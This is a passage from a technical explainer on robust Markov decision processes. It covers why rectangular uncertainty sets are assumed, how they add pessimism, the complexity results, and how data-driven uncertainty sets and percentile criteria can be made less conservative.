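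The result also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the same mistake affected all 100 estimates equally, the standard error of the total would be 5, and its 95% interval would extend 9.8 on either side. The separate intervals would then be exactly right, as they were for the two landings that both needed a west wind. Even if every pair of errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the interval for the total would extend about 3.2 on either side instead of 0.98.

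Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) make a related objection in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. They write that uncoupled sets in effect assume that every parameter takes its worst value at the same time, which rarely happens in practice. They consider states whose parameters usually equal their nominal values but sometimes deviate. If the deviations are independent and each is unlikely, few states are likely to deviate together, so the paper proposes limiting the number that can. This argument doesn't need errors to cancel, because most states have no error.

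### Links between actions in the same state

An s-rectangular set can keep links between the actions of one state, and a coin toss can then raise the guarantee, as the earlier example with prizes of 50 and 100 showed. The skipper is in the same position if she has time for only one of the two landings today. Her two actions succeed with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is again between 0.2 and 0.8.

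With an sa-rectangular set, the guarantee is only 0.2. If an s-rectangular set keeps the two probabilities adding up to 1, and the skipper chooses the first landing with probability $x$, her worst-case value is

$$\min_{0.2\le p\le0.8}\big[xp+(1-x)(1-p)\big]=\min\{0.8-0.6x,\;0.2+0.6x\}.$$

This is highest at $x=0.5$, where it equals 0.5. With the sa-rectangular set, the skipper would accept a guaranteed 0.4 to stay in port, although choosing between the landings by coin toss is worth 0.5 in every plausible model.

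The improvement requires randomising. A skipper who always goes to the first landing has a worst-case value of 0.2 under either set, because $p$ may be 0.2. More generally, a deterministic stationary policy has the same worst-case value over an s-rectangular set and over its sa-rectangular relaxation, because it uses only one row of probabilities in each state and the relaxation doesn't change the range of any single row. Grand-Clément notes that random choices may be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments. A hospital that refuses to randomise gets no better guarantee from the s-rectangular set.

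An s-rectangular set can also help when the actions aren't exact opposites. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets that give each state a fixed budget of error to share among its actions. Suppose two actions both have an estimated success probability of 0.5, and nature can lower the two probabilities by a total of 0.3. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0.2, because nature can apply the whole reduction to that action. Mixing them equally guarantees 0.35, because each reduction affects only half of the choices. If nature could lower each probability by 0.3 separately, the guarantee would be 0.2 however the planner mixed them.

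Ho and colleagues write that s-rectangular sets restrict conservatism in this way and typically lead to better policies, for example when the planner estimates the set from data. But these sets don't help with the original two-day route, because the two landings are different states and an s-rectangular set still lets nature make both calls unlikely to succeed.

### How pessimism reaches earlier states

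The Bellman equation computes each state's value from the values of later states, so a later value that is too low usually makes the earlier ones too low as well. Each step can also add further pessimism.

Suppose a project pays 1 if it passes all ten of its stages and 0 if it fails any of them. At each stage, 90 of 100 recorded attempts succeeded, so the estimated success probability is 0.9, with a 95% interval from about 0.84 to 0.96. In the nominal model, the project is worth $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$.

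The robust calculation works backward from the last stage, before which the project's worst-case value is 0.84. One stage earlier it is $0.84\times0.84\approx0.71$, and at the start it is $0.84^{10}\approx0.17$. Lowering each probability by about 7% therefore halves the project's value. If the ten errors are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the probability of passing all ten stages has a lower end of about 0.28. An owner with an alternative worth 0.25 would therefore abandon the project based on the rectangular bound but continue it based on the interval.

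The error also builds up when rewards continue for a long time. Suppose the boat repeats its two-day route forever, with a daily discount factor of 0.9. One trip is worth at least 0.92 in the coupled set, but only 0.38 in the relaxation, a difference of 0.54. The discounted totals over all trips are about 4.8 and 2.0, a difference of about 2.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference in totals grows to about 30.

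Pessimism about a later state can reverse which outcomes the planner tries to avoid. Suppose again that the boat makes a single trip without discounting, but now it first drifts on an uncertain current. It reaches the start of the two-landing route with probability $q$, which is between 0.3 and 0.7. Otherwise, it reaches a port where it earns a sure 0.7.

In the coupled set, the route is worth 1 and the port 0.7, so nature sets $q=0.3$ to make the boat miss the route more often. The worst-case value is $0.3\times1+0.7\times0.7=0.79$. Under the relaxation, the route is valued at only 0.4, less than the port, so nature sets $q=0.7$ to send the boat to the route more often. The worst-case value falls to $0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.7=0.49$.

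If a tow to the port costs 0.1, a skipper who relies on the relaxation will pay for it, because a certain 0.6 is better than the 0.49 that the relaxation gives for drifting. Yet in every model she thinks possible, drifting is worth more than the port and would have earned her at least 0.79 on average.

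## Why do most methods assume rectangularity anyway?

Planners accept the extra pessimism mainly because rectangular problems are easy to solve. A computer can often find a robust policy for a rectangular set almost as quickly as it solves an ordinary MDP. For a coupled set, even computing the worst-case value of one given policy may take an impractical amount of time. Economists also adopted rectangularity because it ensures that a plan that looks best today still looks best tomorrow.

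### Nature's problem becomes an ordinary MDP

Suppose the decision maker fixes a stationary policy, and nature then chooses the model in which that policy does worst. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* treats nature's problem as another MDP with the same states. In each state $s$, nature's actions are the plausible transition probabilities in $\mathcal{U}_s$, and its reward is the negative of the decision maker's expected reward.

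A stationary deterministic policy for nature picks one element of $\mathcal{U}_s$ in each state. If the set is s-rectangular, every such combination is a model in $\mathcal{U}$, so nature faces the same kind of problem as a decision maker who knows the transition probabilities. By the standard theory, one model is then worst from every starting state, and value iteration finds it. If the set is coupled, some combinations, such as the one that gives both calls on the skipper's two-landing route a success probability of 0.2, are not models in $\mathcal{U}$.

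The decision maker's own problem adds a maximum over policies. Here the theory also needs the set to be compact, which for probabilities just means closed, and convex, which means that it contains every average of its models. Under these conditions it makes no difference whether the decision maker or nature commits first:

$$\max_{\pi\ \text{stationary}}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P)\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;\max_{\pi\ \text{stationary}}R(\pi,P).$$

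The usual minimax theorems don't directly prove this, because the return is a complicated function of both the policy and the model. But within a single state, the expression in the robust Bellman equation is linear in the action probabilities and linear in the transition probabilities, so a minimax theorem applies. Rectangularity then lets us combine the solutions for the separate states into one policy and one model.

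The equality explains why a robust policy needs no memory. If the decision maker knows that the model is the one attaining the minimum on the right-hand side, no policy, even one with memory, beats the best stationary policy. So no policy can guarantee more than the right-hand side, and some stationary policy guarantees the left-hand side, which is the same number. Grand-Clément also proves that a single stationary policy achieves this guarantee from every starting state.

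| Closed uncertainty set | Is some stationary policy best? | Can it be deterministic? | Is one policy best from every start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Always | Always | Always |
| s-rectangular and convex | Always | Not always | Always |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Not always | Not always | Always, if only stationary policies compete |
| Coupled | Not always | Not always | Not always |

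Value iteration finds these policies in a predictable number of passes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so that returns lie between 0 and 10. If value iteration starts from a guess of zero for every state, Grand-Clément's bounds guarantee a policy within 0.01 of the best after 98 passes, however many states there are. The number of passes grows as the discount factor approaches 1. The answer is approximate because the exact best policy for an s-rectangular set may involve irrational probabilities. In one two-state example, the best policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73.

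How long each pass takes depends on the type of set. An sa-rectangular set requires only a separate minimisation for each action, but an s-rectangular set requires finding the random mixture of actions that does best in the worst case, which is harder. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used general-purpose solvers for this step, an approach Ho and colleagues consider suitable mainly for small problems.

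The 2026 method of Ho and colleagues replaces the step with a few simpler problems. Each problem is to find how far an action's probabilities must move from their nominal values to lower the action's value to a given level. On sets that give each state an error budget, the method is several orders of magnitude faster than a commercial solver, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. Ho and colleagues also warn that an earlier fast method by Derman and colleagues can be conservative because its worst-case "probabilities" may be negative or fail to add up to 1.

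### Evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard

Without rectangularity, the problem can be computationally hard even when the decision maker has no choices to make. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to determine whether a map of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

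The proof turns the map into a robust MDP. Each of the $n$ towns is a state. A traveller starts at home and earns 1 on every day she is there, including the first. She has only one action in each town, so there is only one policy. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road. As in any MDP, the probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1. Here the probabilities on the roads into each town must also add up to 1. This extra rule couples the states, because raising the probability on one road into a town leaves less for the other roads into it.

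Nature wants to keep the traveller away from home. The rule about incoming roads implies that the average gap between her visits is at most $n$ days. For a given average, discounting makes irregular gaps worth more to her than regular ones, so nature would like every gap to last exactly $n$ days. Her return would then be

$$1+\gamma^{n}+\gamma^{2n}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

and it cannot be lower. But every gap lasts exactly $n$ days only if she tours all the towns before coming home. Randomising between roads doesn't get nature around this, because any permitted probabilities are an average of plans that use one road out of each town, and each of those plans would have to be a complete tour. The worst-case value therefore equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when the map has a Hamiltonian cycle. With four towns and a discount factor of 0.9, a worst-case value of about 2.91 means that there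 is such a round trip, and anything higher means that there isn't.

An algorithm that could always evaluate this policy quickly would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. Dropping the rule about incoming roads makes the set rectangular and the evaluation easy, but the result no longer solves the Hamiltonian cycle problem. If the traveller can reach a loop that avoids home, nature sends her round it forever, and her return is 1 whether or not the map has a complete tour.

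Finding a good robust policy can be hard even when evaluating one is easy. If the uncertainty set is a finite list of models, a computer can find a policy's worst-case value by calculating its return in each model. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is still NP-hard. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost lies between 0 and 10, and even finding a policy within 3.6 of the best is NP-hard.

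This result contradicts published claims, including some in an earlier paper by Kitamura and others, that improving a policy in small steps efficiently finds a near-optimal one for any compact set. Kitamura and colleagues give a counterexample with only three states and two models. In it, the method stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1.

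### The best policy may depend on the past and on the starting point

An agent can learn about the model from what happens. Suppose the wind either always blows from the west or always from the east, and the skipper visits one landing every day. After one day she knows which, and she can dock every day from then on. Under a stationary policy she can't use what she has learned, so she can do no better than toss a coin each morning.

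Grand-Clément gives an example with this structure. Its set is s-rectangular because the unknown wind affects only one state, but it is not convex. If $p$, the probability of a west wind, can also take any value in between, the worst case is $p = 1/2$. Past winds then provide no useful information, and a daily coin toss is as good as any policy. This is why the theorem for s-rectangular sets requires convexity.

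With a coupled set, memory can help even if the set is convex. Suppose $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and is the same every day. In port, the skipper must decide whether to wait for a west wind or an east wind, and she earns 1 if the wind she chose comes within two days. The two choices succeed with probabilities $1-(1-p)^2$ and $1-p^2$. If she ignores the past, the best she can do is choose by coin toss, which guarantees 0.5. If she waits for whichever wind blew yesterday, her chance of success is

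$$p\,[1-(1-p)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-p^2]=1-p+p^2,$$

which is never below 0.75. A stationary policy can't do this, because she is in the same state, in port, whichever way the wind blew. In the rectangular relaxation, yesterday's wind is no guide to tomorrow's, because nature may use a different $p$ for each state.

In this example she could add yesterday's wind to the state, but in a longer problem the useful history may keep growing. Because discounting gives the distant future almost no weight, a policy that eventually stops using its memory can come as close to the best guarantee as she likes. Grand-Clément points out that the more precision she asks for, the longer the policy may have to keep using its memory.

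For a coupled set, the best robust policy can also depend on where the process starts, so the planner has to specify the start before she can choose a policy. In the last section, a planner who was equally likely to start in either of two states guaranteed herself 1/4 by accepting a bet half the time in the second state, as a hedge against the first. If she is certain to start in the second state, she has nothing to hedge and should always decline the bet. No single policy is best in both cases, even if it can use the whole history.

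### Could a weaker assumption do the same job?

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a compact convex uncertainty set must be s-rectangular if a planner is to evaluate policies with a Bellman equation for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions.

For every coupled convex set, some rewards make the Bellman equation too pessimistic because, as noted earlier, it solves the set's rectangular relaxation. That relaxation contains some model that the set does not. Because the set is convex, a flat boundary can separate this model from it, so some weighting of the transition probabilities gives the extra model a lower score than any model in the set. If those weights are the rewards of a one-step problem in which every state and action is equally likely, the relaxation has a strictly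 lower worst case than the original set.

Requiring one policy to be best from every starting state also leads to rectangularity. Grand-Clément shows this for problems with at least two states and two actions. If a compact convex uncertainty set has such a policy for all rewards and discount factors, the set must be s-rectangular, even if the policy can use the whole history. If the policy can also always be deterministic, the set must be sa-rectangular.

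These theorems cover all possible rewards, and a planner has only one set of rewards to worry about. The best-studied restriction is that the reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state:

$$r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s'')\quad\text{for all }s,a,s',s''.$$

Under this assumption, a compact set works with the Bellman equation exactly when it passes the following test. For every stationary policy $\pi$ and every list of values $V$ for the next states, some single model in $\mathcal{U}$ must make

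$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

as low as possible in every state $s$ at once. This is easier to pass than the general test because the same list $V$ applies in every state. The factor-based sets from the last section, known as r-rectangular sets, pass this test, though with general rewards they can be NP-hard to solve.

Non-rectangular sets that work with the ordinary Bellman equation don't reduce pessimism. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that each can be replaced by a rectangular set that gives the same worst-case values and leads to the same policies. In slides for a 2025 talk, *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, they remark that for such problems "non-rectangularity appears useless". To raise the guarantee by using links between states, a planner therefore needs more than the ordinary Bellman equation on the original states.

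She also can't always satisfy the reward assumption by rewriting the problem. In an ordinary MDP she can replace each reward with its expected value, but if the transition probabilities are uncertain, so is that expected value. She could instead add a state for each outcome and assign the reward to that state. On the skipper's route, she would add a "docked" and a "missed" state for each landing. Rewards would then depend only on the current state, but the worst $p$ would still be low at the first landing and high at the second, so the set would still fail the test.

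If only the rewards are uncertain, the planner doesn't need rectangularity to find a robust policy. With known transitions, the return is the sum of the rewards weighted by how often the policy collects each one, so it is linear in the rewards. Grand-Clément shows that for any compact set of rewards, some stationary policy is best, provided policies cannot react to the rewards they observe. For a finite list of reward functions, the planner can find this policy with a linear program. The best policy may still depend on the starting point.

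The problem can become hard again when both rewards and transitions are uncertain. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard, even with sa-rectangular transitions, if the costs come from a finite list that links the states. Just deciding whether any policy meets several robust constraints at once can also be NP-hard.

### Keeping to the plan

The economists Epstein and Schneider introduced rectangular sets of beliefs for a different purpose, to keep a person's plans consistent over time. They considered a person who holds a set of probability distributions over future events, judges a plan by its lowest expected utility, and updates every distribution by Bayes' rule as events unfold. Unless the set is rectangular, this person may make a plan today and want to abandon it tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

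To see why, let $X$ be a plan's total return and $s_1$ the next state that the planner will see. For any uncertainty set,

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_P[X]\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[X\mid s_1]\Big].$$

Nature picks one model for the whole future on the left side, but picks again on the right side after the planner has seen $s_1$. The two sides are equal when the set is rectangular, so a plan whose later steps are optimal when the planner reaches them is also optimal today. When the set is coupled, the left side can be higher, and today's optimal plan may include steps that look suboptimal when the planner reaches them.

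The planner who intends to accept the bet half the time will want to change her plan if she reaches the second state. She learns nothing about $p$ by getting there, so it can still be anything from 0 to 1. Accepting the bet half the time now has a worst-case value of −1/2, while declining is worth 0, so she wants to decline. If she had foreseen this, she would have known that her real guarantee was 0, not 1/4.

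A planner who used the rectangular relaxation would have planned to decline from the start. She would never change her mind, but her guarantee would also be 0. Rectangularity achieves consistency here by making the original plan as cautious as the later one.

How much this matters depends on whether the planner can commit to a policy. The robust objective assumes she fixes one at the start. A program that carries out that policy gets the full guarantee of 1/4, so consistency is a weak reason to accept a lower one. A controller that re-solves the problem at every step will abandon the hedge, just as the planner wanted to.

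Risk-averse planning involves a similar trade-off. Suppose two fair coins each pay 1 for heads and nothing for tails, and a cautious person values a gamble at the average of its worst half of outcomes. The total is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4, so the worst half averages 0.5. If she applies the rule one toss at a time, the worst half of each toss pays nothing, so she values the gamble at 0.

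Grand-Clément shows that both calculations are worst cases over sets of models. Applying the rule one toss at a time corresponds to an sa-rectangular set, in which nature can double the probability of any outcome at every toss. Nature can then make two tails certain, although their true probability is 1/4. Applying the rule to the total corresponds to a coupled set, in which nature can at most double the probability of a whole sequence, so two tails has a probability of at most 1/2.

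The step-by-step rule is consistent over time, but the value it assigns to a gamble can depend on when the person learns the results. If she saw both coins at once, the rule would value the same gamble at 0.5.

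## How much of the pessimism comes from building the uncertainty set from data?

Rectangularity makes a robust problem easy to solve, but the planner still has to choose the size of each part of the uncertainty set. Sets built from data in the usual way are often much larger than the planner's guarantee requires. In one small example below, this excess accounts for more than three-quarters of the allowance for error.

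### The standard recipe

For each state-action pair, the planner takes the observed share of transitions to each next state as her nominal probabilities, $\hat p_{s,a}$. She then treats every distribution within a certain distance of $\hat p_{s,a}$ as plausible. The usual choice is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard radius:

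$$\|p-\hat p_{s,a}\|_1\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}}\,\ln\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n_{s,a}$ is the number of observed transitions from the pair $(s,a)$, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the chance of error that the planner accepts. Each region excludes the true probabilities with a chance of at most $\delta/(SA)$, so the chance that any of the $SA$ regions does so is at most $\delta$. The planner then computes a robust policy over the product of the regions.

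A radius of 0.5 lets nature move a probability of 0.25 from the best next state to the worst. The table uses $\delta=0.05$. If only some states can follow a state-action pair, their number replaces $S$ in the exponent.

| Possible next states | State-action pairs | Observations of each pair | Radius | Probability nature can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 20 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
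| 10 | 200 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.25 | 0.62 |

Quadrupling the observations of each pair halves the radius. Having ten times as many pairs hardly changes it, because the number of pairs appears only inside the logarithm, but having ten times as many next states more than doubles it. To keep the radius fixed, the observations of each pair must therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of next states. A larger problem also has more pairs, so the whole dataset must grow with about the square of the number of states.

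The formula contains $2^S$ because the L1 distance depends on the largest error in the total probability of any group of next states, and there are about $2^S$ groups. A planner who knew how the next states ranked from best to worst would need to check only about $S$ groups: the best state, the best two, and so on. Petrik and Russell show that $S$ then replaces $2^S$ in the formula. In the last row of the table, this would cut the radius from 1.25 to 0.51. The planner usually doesn't know the ranking in advance, but the comparison shows how much of the radius protects against errors that may not matter.

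The choice of formula matters even with only two next states. In the workshop, 16 of 20 machines lasted the day and 190 of 200 repairs succeeded. At joint 95% confidence, the L1 formula gives lowest plausible probabilities of 0.44 for running and 0.84 for repairing, so the best guarantee is about 7.5. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) also considers exact binomial intervals, which are calculated directly from the probabilities of the possible counts. With the same data and joint confidence, these intervals raise the lowest plausible probabilities to about 0.53 and 0.90, and the guarantee to about 8.1.

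If a state-action pair has no observations, the same paper treats every distribution as plausible. In the worst case, an untried action then leads straight to the worst state.

### The percentile criterion

The planner wants a return she can rely on, and she may not need to know the whole model to get one. Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed the percentile criterion mentioned earlier, which targets this return directly, and they developed it further in their 2010 paper:

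$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Pr_{P\sim f}\big[R(\pi,P)\ge y\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

where $f$ is the planner's probability distribution over models, given the data. For any one policy, the return it reaches with probability $1-\delta$ is its value-at-risk, a term from finance. Setting $\delta=0$ gives the worst case, and $\delta=0.5$ gives the median.

If an uncertainty set contains the true model with probability 95%, a robust policy satisfies the percentile constraint when $y$ is set to the policy's worst-case value over that set. But the highest $y$ that satisfies the constraint may be much higher. Planners solve the robust problem instead because the percentile problem is NP-hard in general (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*).

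Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, report that Delage and Mannor could solve the problem efficiently when only the rewards are uncertain and follow a normal distribution. Their method instead handles a finite list of models with known probabilities, using a binary variable for each model to indicate whether the policy may miss its target under that model. This allows any links between states, but the problem remains NP-hard. They tested the method on stocks of relief supplies for slow-onset disasters such as famine and drought.

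Percentiles are hard to optimise partly because the planner can't calculate them one state at a time. Suppose a policy visits two states. Its action in each state earns 1 with probability 96% over the plausible models and 0 otherwise, independently of the other state. At the 95% level, each state is worth 1. But the probability that both actions earn 1 is only about 92%, so the total at that level is 1, not the 2 you would get by adding the states' separate values.

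In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study objectives that depend only on how the return is distributed across models. They prove that, under mild conditions, only the worst case, the best case and the average fit ordinary dynamic programming.

### Why covering the whole model is unnecessary

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from Behzadian and colleagues to show how unnecessarily conservative a confidence region can be. An action has three possible outcomes, two with a reward of 0.25 and one with a reward of −1. The planner's beliefs about their probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with parameters 10, 10 and 1. This means she thinks the two good outcomes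 are about equally likely and the bad one is rare. She wants a guarantee that holds with 80% probability.

If the bad outcome has probability $q$, the expected return is $0.25-1.25q$, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between the good outcomes. Under her beliefs, $q$ is below 0.077 with probability 80%. The exact guarantee is therefore about 0.15, although Lobo and colleagues put it at 0.17.

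An L1 ball that contains the true distribution with probability 80% must also allow for errors in the split between the two good outcomes, where most of the uncertainty lies. Lobo and colleagues find that the ball needs a radius of 0.277. Changing the split doesn't lower the return, so in the worst case the whole radius goes to raising $q$ from about 0.05 to 0.18, which reduces the guarantee to 0.025.

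Under the planner's own beliefs, $q$ has only about a 2% chance of exceeding 0.18, so her 80% guarantee holds with about 98% probability. Her average return is 0.19, and the ball subtracts about 0.165 from it for possible error, when subtracting 0.037 would have been enough for an 80% guarantee.

The waste grows with the number of next states. With plenty of data, the errors are roughly normal, and a planner who protects a single weighted sum of the probabilities allows for 1.64 standard errors at the 95% level. Lobo and colleagues prove that any Bayesian region covering the whole distribution must be wider in at least one direction, by a factor of about

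$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,0.95}}}{1.64},$$

where $\chi^2_{S-1,\,0.95}$ is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. This factor is about 2.5 for 10 next states, 6.7 for 100 and 20 for 1,000. More data shrinks both allowances but leaves their ratio unchanged. The ellipsoid in the earlier 100-state calculation was too wide for the same reason.

A guarantee can hold even when the uncertainty set misses the true model, as the workshop example showed. The guarantee for running the machine would be the same with a set containing only 0.6 as with the owner's whole range, even though the true value is almost certainly not exactly 0.6.

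Petrik and Russell state the exact requirement for problems where rewards do not depend on the next state. Let $\hat v$ be the robust policy's worst-case values and $p^*_{s,a}$ the true probabilities. The guarantee holds if

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p^*_{s,a}(s')\,\hat v(s')$$

for every state and the action that the policy takes there. A region that contains the true probabilities satisfies this inequality for every possible list of values, but the planner needs it for only one.

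### Choosing the policy after seeing the data

The planner doesn't know which list of values she needs until she has seen the data. Suppose 20 actions each succeed half the time, and she tries them all equally often. For each action she calculates a lower bound that is correct 95% of the time, then picks the action with the highest bound. That bound is too high whenever any of the 20 is, which happens with probability $1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$.

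In a frequentist treatment, the true model $P_0$ is fixed and the dataset $D$ is random. If $\pi_D$ and $y_D$ are the policy and the guarantee that the planner computes from $D$, the requirement is

$$\Pr_{D\sim P_0}\big[R(\pi_D,P_0)\ge y_D\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

If the uncertainty set contains the true model, its guarantee holds for every policy at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. Some of the pessimism that looked wasteful is therefore needed to allow that choice.

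In a Bayesian treatment, the data are fixed and the model is uncertain. Once the planner has the data, the policy and its values are fixed too, so she needs only a 95% probability statement about that policy's return. If her prior is right, that statement remains valid even though she used the same data to choose the policy.

But suppose her prior in the example treats the 20 success rates as unrelated and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She then expects some actions to be much better than others and trusts the best record too much. Her guarantee would hold in 95% of cases if the success rates really were drawn from that prior, but it would fail far more often when all the actions are equally good.

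### Smaller and better-shaped sets

Petrik and Russell first replace the L1 formula with a Bayesian credible region. They draw 1,000 samples from the posterior, the distribution over models given the prior and the data. For each state-action pair, they measure how far each sample is from the average and choose the smallest radius that leaves out at most a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the samples.

They also propose RSVF, which starts with a guess at the value of each state and builds small L1 balls that extend just far enough in the harmful direction for those values, without trying to cover the true model. It then solves the robust MDP. If the balls are not safe for the new values, it adds these values to its list and rebuilds the balls. The loop may never end, in which case the planner can fall back on credible regions for the remaining pairs.

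Petrik and Russell tested these sets on a single transition to five states with values from 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets of each size. A 95% bound should fail about 5% of the time. The bounds from the L1 formula and the credible regions never failed, while those from RSVF failed about 5% of the time and were tighter. In complete MDPs, however, even the RSVF bounds never failed, so they were too conservative.

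Behzadian and colleagues keep a region that covers the true model but change its shape. They prove that the robust guarantee falls short of the best percentile return by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest span of any state-action pair's region. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected values over the models in the region. In the three-outcome example, a good shape would limit $q$ tightly and the split between the good outcomes loosely.

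The algorithm first solves the nominal problem to estimate the value of each next state. It then puts tighter limits on the probabilities of states with extreme values and resizes the region until it again has the required coverage. The table compares the resulting 95% guarantees with those from ordinary L1 balls. Each number is the gap between the best nominal return and the guarantee, divided by the absolute value of that return.

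| Problem | Bayesian, ordinary | Bayesian, reshaped | Frequentist, ordinary | Frequentist, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming up a river | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Replacing a machine | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Controlling a growing population | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Managing an inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

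Reshaping shrank the gap by an average factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian tests and 1.6 in the frequentist ones (geometric means). Most of the frequentist improvement came from two problems, and the gap hardly changed in the other three. The frequentist theorem requires the planner to choose the shape and the size from different data.

Lobo and colleagues avoid building a set at all. They replace nature's minimum in the Bellman equation with a low percentile over the posterior:

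$$v(s)=\max_a\;\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}\Big[\sum_{s'}\tilde p_{s,a}(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde p_{s,a}$ is uncertain, and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ is the value that the sum reaches with probability $1-\alpha$. Using $\alpha=\delta$ would repeat the mistake in the two-state example, so $\alpha$ is set to $\delta/S$ instead. In that example, $\alpha$ would be 0.025 and each state would be worth 0. The resulting bound of 0 is safe but below the correct percentile, which is 1.

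Lobo and colleagues then tested the policies on new models drawn from the posterior. The table gives the return each policy reached with 95% probability, averaged over repeated training runs.

| Method | River | Inventory | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile Bellman equation | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Credible regions, reshaped L1 balls | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Credible regions, ordinary L1 balls | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
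| Standard concentration formula | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

These numbers measure what the policies earned, so the larger sets led to worse decisions as well as looser guarantees. A method that gives more weight to average performance did slightly better on the inventory problem, with 461, and also did better on the river and population problems when the required confidence was only 70%. However, it offers no percentile guarantee. Lobo and colleagues note that their own method ignores correlations between the transition probabilities of different states and actions.

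### How much depends on the prior

The training and test models in that experiment came from the same posterior, so the results don't show what happens when the posterior is wrong. In Petrik and Russell's river problem, credible regions with an uninformative prior improved only slightly on the standard formula. They helped more when the prior contained useful information about the problem.

In the workshop, a prior can change the decision. Suppose the owner initially considers every survival probability for running the machine equally likely. After 16 successes in 20, the survival probability is above about 0.615 with 95% confidence, so running guarantees about 7.5, which is less than the 8.1 from repairing.

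Now suppose she starts with a prior worth 40 observations of similar machines, 32 of which survived. The lower bound rises to about 0.71 and the guarantee for running rises to 8.4, so she runs the machine. If the other machines were in better condition than hers, this guarantee may be false.

Behzadian and colleagues recommend hierarchical priors, which let records from some states inform estimates for others. They offer frequentist sets as an alternative when a good prior is hard to construct, but warn that these may need too much data.

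### Calibrating the set on new data

Conformal prediction sets the size of a region without a prior. The planner scores how badly her model predicts each example in a separate calibration dataset and uses roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as the radius. If the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the order of all these cases carries no information, its score will be within the radius with probability at least 95%.

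*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies this method to a learned model that predicts a compressed representation of future observations. The score measures how much the predicted distribution over representations differs from the one computed after the observation arrives, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting guarantee applies to the next representation and is not a 95% bound on a policy's long-run return. A new policy may also visit situations unlike those in the calibration data, which would violate exchangeability.

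*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) chooses the shape of the uncertainty set to minimise the worst-case loss, then recalibrates its size on an independent dataset. Using the same data for both steps tends to make the set too small, for the same reason that the best of the 20 lower bounds was unreliable. The method is for one-off decisions, so applying it to an MDP would still require a way to control errors over many steps.

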